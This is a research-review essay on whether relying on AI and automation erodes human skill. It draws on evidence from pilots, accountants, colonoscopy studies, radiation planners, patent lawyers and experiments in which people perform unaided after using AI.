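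Even a real decline would be hard to detect. Suppose the manager chooses the better supplier 70% of the time when in practice, and 60% of the time after several years of relying on AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 356 unaided decisions from each period. At 20 contracts a year, each set would take nearly 18 years to collect. The firm would also have to know which supplier was better, which it rarely does. Testing the manager on invented cases would be much faster, but it would only work for questions whose answers somebody already knows.

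The best available evidence therefore concerns parts of judgment that researchers can test, such as keeping track of a situation, noticing that something is wrong and working out why.

### Airline pilots

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

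Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who had never stopped flying. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator. All had once had considerable practice flying by hand and navigating with radio beacons. Only two still sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) switched off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

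The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. Without the two aids, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on five of 48 occasions during the arrival, compared with one of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Nearly all of them could tune in a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged where to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one of the 16 completed the sequence without an error. The serious mistakes happened when pilots stopped checking where they were and what had to come next.

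The researchers also introduced instrument failures and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally alert pilots to them. When one altimeter gave a false reading, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters. Twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised diagnosing failures in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar ones.

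An experimenter periodically asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing. However, inattentive pilots might navigate worse regardless of how much automation they had used.

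The study had no earlier test of these pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Their results match those from 1971, which makes skill loss a reasonable explanation. The pilots' errors in navigation and diagnosis are more relevant to AI than their hand-flying, because keeping track of a situation and questioning a plausible reading are closer to what the purchasing manager does. The manager is worse off in one respect, because no alarm follows a bad decision the way one soon does when a pilot drifts off altitude.

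The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is often described as a case of pilots losing their skills to automation. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand. They pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew noticed the loss of reliable speed readings but did not carry out the checklist for it. The chief investigator, quoted in DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), said the co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall.

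The Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012) reported that investigators blamed poor training in flying highly automated aircraft. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so the crash looks more like a case of never learning that skill ("never-skilling") than of losing it ("deskilling").

In a similar failure in Casner's simulator, every speed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots identified the problem, but 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, which is the right response and the opposite of what the Air France crew did, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the rest set it off between four and 13 times.

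Pilots in automated cockpits also need skills beyond flying by hand. In 1997 Warren Vanderburgh, a captain at American Airlines, gave a talk about pilots who had become used to following the magenta course line on their displays. His team attributed 68% of the problems it reviewed to mismanaged automation, according to *Who's Flying the Plane?* (Schooling, 2026). He thought a pilot's professional skill lay in choosing the right level of automation for the moment, including when to drop to a lower one. Deciding when to stop relying on an AI is a similar skill, and people who always rely on the AI get no practice at it.

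### The accounting firm

The closest precedent for AI in office work comes from a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, between 2016 and 2020. The researchers set out to study automation in general and came across the loss of skill by accident.

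The work was fixed-asset accounting, which involves spreading the cost of buildings, machines and vehicles over the years a company uses them. In the firm's country, tax and accounting rules give different figures, and someone has to track the difference from year to year. In 2008 the firm bought software that did this and produced the finished tax reports. One accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all."

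The software could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. They submitted its reports without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office asked about an unclear item, one accountant pasted in the software's suggested answer. The firm had assigned one person to keep up with the rules and teach the others, but never tested what the others knew.

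In 2015 the firm stopped using the software to simplify its computer systems, and the one person responsible for the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. The accountants had not recorded the difference between the two sets of figures because they didn't know the software had been recording it. The firm had to call in consultants from the software company to reconstruct the missing entries.

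Recovery was slow. The accountants studied the old software's manual, worked backwards from its past reports and took courses that the firm now made compulsory. By mid-2017, their skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. The software made the work easier and was so reliable that the accountants saw no reason to attend to the work. Their knowledge faded, which made them depend on the software even more. Managers saw the time saved and had no reason to pay for training.

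The case shows clearly that the firm could no longer do the work, but less clearly how much skill any individual had lost. The researchers relied on people's recollections and never tested how well anyone worked without the software. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never mastered the harder cases, so part of the problem was never-skilling. The firm also lost its best-informed employee at an especially bad time. The years of saved labour may have been worth the disruption. Rinta-Kahila (2024) later reported that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble.

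Much of this carries over to AI, which also gives people finished work with explanations they can ignore. The main difference is that a tax report is either right or wrong and an outside body checks it, so the accountants learned within months that something was missing. A purchasing department that lost its ability to weigh up suppliers would have no outside body to point out its mistakes.

### Satellite navigation and memory

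Evidence about satellite navigation is weaker. In 2020 Dahmani and Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers with computer-generated mazes, and retested 13 of them three years later. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, which reviews research on cognitive offloading, reports that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and that their memory declined more steeply over the three years. The heavier users did not report having a worse sense of direction to begin with, which Dahmani and Bohbot took as a sign that the devices were the cause.

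Thirteen people are too few to settle that. Nobody assigned the drivers to use the devices or go without, so some other difference between them, such as how often they visited unfamiliar places, could explain the decline. Moving through a virtual maze also differs from finding one's way across a city.

In 2011 Sparrow and colleagues reported a better-known effect of offloading, that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. Parts of that result have repeatedly failed to replicate. A meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Some of that association may arise because healthier people find technology easier to use. The finding also concerns general mental decline, which a person could avoid while still losing a particular skill.

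If the effect of satellite navigation is real, it would be relevant to AI because drivers still do most of the task. They steer and watch the road, while the device makes every decision about the route. The purchasing manager likewise still signs contracts and deals with suppliers after letting AI choose which suppliers to use.

### Calculators in schools

Calculators are the usual counterexample. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 classroom studies in 1986, and Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that both reviews found calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

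The detailed results are less reassuring about how students perform without calculators. Hembree and Dessart found that in most grades, students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching did better even on paper-and-pencil tests. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students. Ellington found the clearest gains when students could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, though calculators did no overall harm.

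These students also kept practising, because their teachers continued to teach arithmetic, set exercises and mark them. The studies therefore show that adding a tool to a course need not damage what students learn, but not what happens to adults who let a machine do their arithmetic for 20 years, or to students whose school drops the exercises.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggests that generative AI might differ from earlier tools because they took over storage and calculation, while AI takes over composing the thought itself. The paper treats this as a hypothesis with only early, limited support. It seems plausible for ambiguous decisions, since a student with a calculator still has to set up the problem, but a manager who asks AI which supplier to choose may not have to.

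### What separates harmful losses from harmless ones

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Schooling gives the example of phone numbers, which most people stopped memorising once their phones stored them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive handwriting and changing gear by hand. The four cases differ on three points that might explain when a loss does harm.

| Case | Had people learned the basics first? | Can the tool fail or disappear? | Did anyone check unaided skill? | Outcome |
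|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Yes | Rarely, but lives depend on it | Partly, in regular training | Hand-flying mostly kept; navigation and diagnosis weak |
| Accounting firm | Some had; others knew only standard cases | Yes, the firm withdrew it | No | The firm needed outside help and slowly relearned |
| Satellite navigation | It varies | Sometimes, when the signal drops | No | Possible loss of spatial memory |
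| Calculators in schools | Usually taught alongside | Rarely, and at little cost | Yes, in tests | Mostly no harm; possible harm in one school year |

Learning the basics first helps, but it does not stop skills from fading. Every pilot in Casner's study had learned to navigate by radio beacon, and almost all of them made mistakes when they had to do it again. Early learning seems to protect physical skills better than cognitive ones, which need more regular practice, though it may still make relearning easier. Carl Hendrick, an education writer whom Schooling discusses, argues that pilots like Vanderburgh's had lost ready access to knowledge they already possessed. On that view, AI is a greater threat to new purchasing staff, who risk never learning the skills, than to the manager.

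How much a lost skill matters depends on how often the tool fails and what happens when it does. People don't need to remember phone numbers if their phones almost never lose them and the worst result is a missed call. Losing the skill to fly a plane manually would be serious for a pilot, even if the automation failed just as rarely.

Testing people without their tools reveals lost skills before the tools fail. Teachers who set tests without calculators find out each term who can't do long division, whereas the accounting firm learned of its lost skills from the tax office. But a test works only if it covers the right skill, as the pilots' training for familiar failures shows. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers could look for warning signs where skill is hard to measure, such as workers not knowing what the system is doing or not examining its output. That would be practical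 for decisions about suppliers, though nobody has shown how well these signs predict performance without the system.

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the calculator studies had nearly all the favourable ones. AI used for ambiguous decisions has few of those favourable conditions. New staff may start using it before they have learned to decide alone, and employers seldom test whether anyone still can. It can also fail by giving a persuasive wrong answer, which is harder to notice than an outage. More accurate AI would make such failures rarer, but staff can lose access to accurate software too. The accounting software had been accurate for seven years when the firm withdrew it for reasons unrelated to its performance.

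## Do experienced professionals lose skill after working with AI?

The best-measured evidence on how working with AI affects experienced professionals' skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for early signs of cancer. Spotting a growth on a screen takes less judgment than choosing a supplier, but clinics record what their doctors find. Several clinics have also had AI only on some days or in some rooms, so researchers can compare how well the same doctors work without AI before and after they get used to it. Studies in Poland, Japan and Norway have made this comparison, and only the Polish doctors got worse.

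### What a colonoscopy measures

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera along the colon and inspects the lining while drawing the tube back out. The doctor is looking for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether each box marks a real polyp.

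The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. However, the rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. A clinic that starts seeing younger patients will therefore report a lower rate even if its doctors look just as carefully.

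### The fall in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

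They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Medical papers often express such a change as an odds ratio:

OR = [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the rate before and p₂ the rate after. The raw figures give (145/503) / (226/569), or about 0.73. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, Budzyń and colleagues put it at 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

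A more serious possibility is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second. More of the later unaided patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but the later patients were also slightly younger. The age adjustment only separated patients over 60 from those under 60, and the centres had not recorded the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for American gastroenterologists, adds that it is unclear whether all of the later patients were randomly assigned to go without AI.

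The results with the software switched on also point to a change in who was being examined. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in trials partly because doctors who have used it do worse on the unaided procedures that serve as the comparison. But if the people coming off the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen both with and without AI.

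The study also lacks withdrawal times, which record how long a doctor spends inspecting the colon while removing the scope. Doctors see less when they rush, and they may well have rushed here because their clinics' workload had nearly doubled.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, critics also questioned whether the loss of skill was real, because the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. This objection is only partly convincing. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance but was roughly the same proportional drop as in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063). They are rare enough that a modest fall could go unnoticed, but if the doctors did start missing more growths, those were probably mainly small ones.

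The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a fall small enough to be chance. The centre with the highest starting rate had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

In December 2025, the journal published several letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a reply printed beside that letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

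### Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre put detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They then plotted a running tally of results, in which a lasting improvement or decline appears as a change in slope.

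Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the software arrived got better at unaided colonoscopy over the three years. Doctors who had found them in fewer patients showed no significant change. But doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and this could hide a loss of skill from using it.

Henry and East pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (February 2026) that doctors in the Japanese data had found about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it (31 against 16), and more of the larger adenomas. They suggested that the software might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, large enough for doctors to see without help.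 The two groups of patients therefore probably differed in ways the matching missed.

The reply is plausible, but it weakens the original study. If one group still had twice as many cancers after matching, the groups may have differed in other ways too. The exchange also concerns how well doctors perform with AI switched on, so it doesn't show whether their unaided skill changed.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied doctors before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Six were experienced, having each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before, and seven were not. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more,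 whether or not it was an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 for the experienced doctors (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the inexperienced (0.79 to 1.34). Three of the six experienced doctors ended with a lower rate than they started with, and three with a higher one.

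### Do the three studies conflict?

The Polish and Norwegian results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors ranges from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. Chance could account for the difference between the two studies' odds ratios, since a rough test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The studies also differed in what they measured and when:

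| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | An adenoma of any size | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked unaided | On days between AI days | In the rooms without AI | After losing the AI |
| Comparison | Three months before and after | Trend over three years | Three phases in a fixed order |
| Change in unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | No decline | No significant change |

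If the Polish doctors missed mainly small adenomas, much of the same problem would not have shown up in the Norwegian measure. Doctors also estimated each polyp's size themselves, so a change in how they estimated could change the measure.

Timing may also matter. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI, and their unaided results held up, so timing can't explain all of the disagreement. Yuichi Mori is an author of both the Polish and Norwegian papers.

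The Norwegian study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from changes in the patients or ordinary learning. This matters most for the inexperienced doctors, who performed their last unaided procedures about two years into the study on average. They might have improved more without the AI. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

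The experienced Norwegian doctors are a different case, because the software had not helped them in the first place. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less inclined to use it well, and some doctors found its alert sound disturbing. Their lack of benefit is not unusual. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a randomised trial at centres that already had high detection rates, found that AI helped junior doctors but did not significantly raise the overall rate. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried the software for three months, found no gain and stopped using it.

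A doctor who ignores the boxes and keeps searching loses little when the boxes disappear. The Norwegian study is therefore good evidence that merely working alongside AI does not damage an expert's skill, but weak evidence about experts who have come to depend on it. These doctors resemble a purchasing manager who reads the AI's recommendation after making up their own mind, not one who has stopped looking into suppliers.

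### "My intuition is rusting"

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied radiation treatment planning, which is closer to an ambiguous decision because several plans may be reasonable for the same patient. Radiation oncologists and their colleagues plan how to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. The researchers spent a year at a North American hospital group that had adopted a system for drafting these plans. They studied 42 people through 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while they worked.

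Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some staff began to say they were less sharp. A senior doctor who used to sense immediately when a complex plan was wrong said the feeling now came less often: "My intuition is rusting." One dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the plans, used to make three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning without the system.

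Ehsan and colleagues tested this only informally, by asking "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch during a workshop. The dosimetrists managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. The researchers report no timings from before the system arrived and no scores for the plans. Working more slowly after months away from manual planning shows that people are out of practice, but not that they make worse decisions.

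The workshops may also have encouraged people to see their experience as a loss of skill. After one participant asked what would happen if the AI failed, others recalled near-misses they "had never connected as skill erosion". They may have recognised a real pattern or reinterpreted ordinary mistakes. The researchers also changed the system partway through the year, adding a record of who had made each decision and why, so participants were not describing the same system throughout.

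Still, the study records changes in behaviour that performance figures would miss. The dosimetrist's plans remained acceptable, but the dosimetrist considered fewer alternatives, which none of the hospital's measurements would have shown. Some senior staff remained careful. One doctor ignored the system's plan in a complicated palliative case because the system could not account for the patient's circumstances. A few people made up exercises to maintain their skills. One clinician made a plan without AI each week, and a physicist got the team to bet a coffee on what the system would recommend before running it.

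Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that relying too much on AI would make them lose skills. Such surveys measure anxiety, and if skill fades unnoticed, as Macnamara and colleagues fear, people could worry about skills they still have and overlook the ones they are losing.

### Lost ability or lowered effort

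A doctor who misses a polyp may no longer be able to recognise it, or may not have looked carefully enough, and only the loss of ability is deskilling. Similarly, a purchasing manager who stops ringing a new supplier's customers may still know exactly what to ask them. In that case a clear instruction may be enough, but if the manager has lost the ability, the firm has to arrange practice or training.

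The fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, if it was real, looks more like lowered effort than lost skill. It appeared within about three months among doctors with decades of experience, who still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. In research on skill decay, people who stopped practising completely took about six months to lose half of what they had gained in training. Experts who still practised regularly should not have lost a fifth of their detection rate in half that time. Budzyń and colleagues themselves propose that doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without AI.

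Some evidence suggests how this might happen. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when detection software was running. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in one of the letters about the Polish study, infer that doctors wait for the software's boxes instead of searching systematically. But as Zhou notes, the experiment did not address how exposure to AI affects later performance. For this habit to explain the Polish results, the doctors would have had to keep it on days when they could see that no boxes were coming.

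Van de Sande and colleagues offer a third possibility, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably finds polyps, doctors may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the colon or deciding what to do about a growth. That could be a good use of their time while the software works, and is dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the software fails. Detection rates alone can't show whether doctors have improved at anything else.

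*The Capability Transfer* (2026) discusses the same distinction using the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, who concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity." But paying people for right answers only partly restored their caution, and the experiments were too short for anyone to lose an ability.

People who put in less effort also get less practice, so they can lose ability if this continues. The dosimetrist who stops after one or two plans can probably still make four this year, but that is less certain after five years of making only one or two.

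### How to tell them apart

The two explanations predict different results in tests that clinics could run:

| Test | If ability has faded | If effort has dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors search recorded videos containing known polyps, aware that it is a test | They miss more than they did before AI | They do about as well as before |
| The clinic rewards careful unaided searching | Detection improves little | Detection recovers quickly |
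| Researchers record withdrawal times and eye movements on days without AI | These may look normal | Doctors search for less time or less widely |
| The clinic removes the AI for good | Detection recovers only with practice | Detection recovers once doctors readjust |

The last test needs frequent measurement. The experienced doctors in Pedersen's study performed an average of 174 colonoscopies each after losing access to the AI. If they had lost some skill, they could have regained it partway through that phase, and their average performance over the whole phase would hide the early dip. Results from the first few weeks would be more informative.

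A convincing study would randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for at least a year. It would test every doctor without AI at the start and end, using both recorded videos and real patients. A second doctor could immediately re-examine some of the patients to count what the first had missed, which would largely keep changes in the mix of patients from distorting the results.

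Budzyń and colleagues recommend a crossover trial, in which each doctor works both with and without AI in a random order. Crossover trials need fewer participants, but a lasting loss of skill would carry over from the AI period into the unaided one, making the two harder to compare. Separate groups would avoid this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, each group would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies, and more in practice because doctors differ. Those numbers are feasible, since the Norwegian study alone included 5,013.

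### A randomised trial with lawyers

The existing study closest to this design is *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* by Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), which followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. The researchers randomly gave some of the lawyers an AI drafting tool and training in how to use it. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that attorneys who did not know which lawyers had the tool scored the work. AI improved drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

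At the end, everyone reviewed and marked up a patent draft without AI, a task that takes considerable judgment because the reviewer has to decide which weaknesses matter and how to fix them. Senior lawyers who had been using AI outscored seniors in the control group by 0.45 standard deviations, which puts the average senior AI user ahead of about two-thirds of the seniors who had worked without it. Junior lawyers who had been using AI did no better on average than juniors in the control group, but more of their scores were either good or poor.

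Three months of using AI therefore seems to have made experienced lawyers better at reviewing a draft without it. They knew they were in an experiment, so the result reflects their ability more than how hard they would try in everyday work. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years, and these lawyers had been trained to use AI well, which many workers never are.

The trial also warrants caution because only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed it, and those who dropped out may have differed between the groups. Under the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), participants were to do the tasks in their own time over a week, which would make a ban on AI difficult to enforce. Google provided the tool and the funding, and six of the seven researchers worked there. The registration lists Google's user-acquisition goals as one reason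 for making the AI group twice as large as the control group.

### Other kinds of work

Medicine offers little comparable evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez reviewed AI in diagnosis, including radiology, and counted only the Polish study as direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical novices learned to read lung scans. AI help improved their later unaided diagnoses, but they had little skill to lose. *Tool and Trainer?* also cites research linking the adoption of clinical recommendation systems to slower learning from experience, so organisations could stop improving even if no one got worse.

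The evidence from customer service is more reassuring. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre workers whose AI assistant sometimes went down. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned useful replies from its suggestions. But speed is only part of the job, and the outages were too short to show how people would cope without the assistant for months.

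Recruiters' work involves more judgment, and the evidence about them mostly concerns effort. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, which Yao also describes, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control*, some junior recruiters feared they could no longer do parts of their job without AI, while others had used it to learn new skills. The study counts carelessness about which tasks to give AI as deskilling. That is a reasonable worry, but a recruiter can be careless in this way and still be able to assess every applicant without AI.

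For software, Yao analysed the records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025. The site does not record AI use, so Yao inferred it from signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among users with no link to elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the elite contests, stronger signs of AI use were not linked to significantly smaller gains. These users may have used AI to support their practice while the others used it to avoid practising, but the data can't show how either group used it.

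Professional players of the board game Go are among the few experts who have clearly learned from AI that outperforms them. He and colleagues cite research in which these players made better decisions in tournaments after studying an AI's moves. Unlike the purchasing manager, they can compare their own move with the AI's in the same position, they eventually find out who won, and they have to play without the AI in tournaments.

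## How do people perform once AI help is taken away?

Unlike professional Go players, who compete unaided in every tournament, most people who work with AI are never tested without it. Several research groups have therefore run experiments in which people use AI for a while and then work alone. In most of these experiments, people who had used AI did worse afterwards than people who had not. The size of the gap depended heavily on how they had used it, and some studies found no gap or found that AI users did better.

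### How the tests work

Researchers usually assign people at random to practise a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Results from outside such experiments are harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they couldn't. Assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the paper does not attribute the difference to AI.

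Even in a randomised experiment, a lower score at the end doesn't mean that anyone got worse. People in the comparison group have been practising too, and practice usually improves them. If A₁ and A₂ are the AI group's average unaided scores before and after the practice period, and C₁ and C₂ are the comparison group's, the effect of using AI is

(A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Suppose two trainee buyers join the purchasing manager's department, and each initially picks the better supplier in 50% of training cases. After a month, the trainee who worked alone gets 65% right and the trainee who used AI gets 55%. The effect is −10 points, even though the second trainee improved by 5 points. Several of the experiments measured only A₂ and C₂, so we can't tell whether participants who used AI lost skill or learned less.

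These experiments also need a comparison group that works without AI, but people in it often cheat. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in the first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Cheating during practice makes the groups more alike, so an experiment that doesn't check for it will probably understate any harm from using AI.

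### How much lower people score

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments that recruited 1,222 Americans and analysed results from 1,058 of them. In the first, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had a chatbot in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, while the comparison group solved 74%.

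Part of that gap probably comes from whom the researchers excluded. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. In total, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group.

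The second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, and removed it when the chatbot was removed. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.2 standard deviations. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), and it is a better estimate than the first experiment's. One of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, so the test partly measured whether people had learned from working through that one.

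The third experiment tested reading comprehension. Each question presented short texts by two authors who disagreed, for example about whether video gaming is a sport, and people chose the option that best described how one author would respond to the other. After five practice questions, people who had used the chatbot answered 76% of the test questions correctly, compared with 89% for those who had not. The analysis covered only 168 people. Of Liu's three tasks, this one comes closest to weighing an argument, though every question had one right answer.

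*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice ones. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version designed as a tutor, and the rest with only their books and notes.

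The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores from 28% to 42% and lowered exam scores from 32% to 27%. The paper reports these changes as a 48% improvement and a 17% reduction relative to the comparison group's scores. The experiment took place in real classes and counted towards students' grades, so the students had more reason to try than Liu's online participants. But they took each exam straight after practising, so the experiment can't show how much they remembered later.

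The chatbot was also wrong about half the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to a practice problem, so students might have done badly in the exam because the chatbot had taught them the wrong method. To check this, Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to its practice problem. The chatbot's errors of logic lowered students' practice scores but had no significant effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. The students had apparently copied the chatbot's solutions, right or wrong, without absorbing them.

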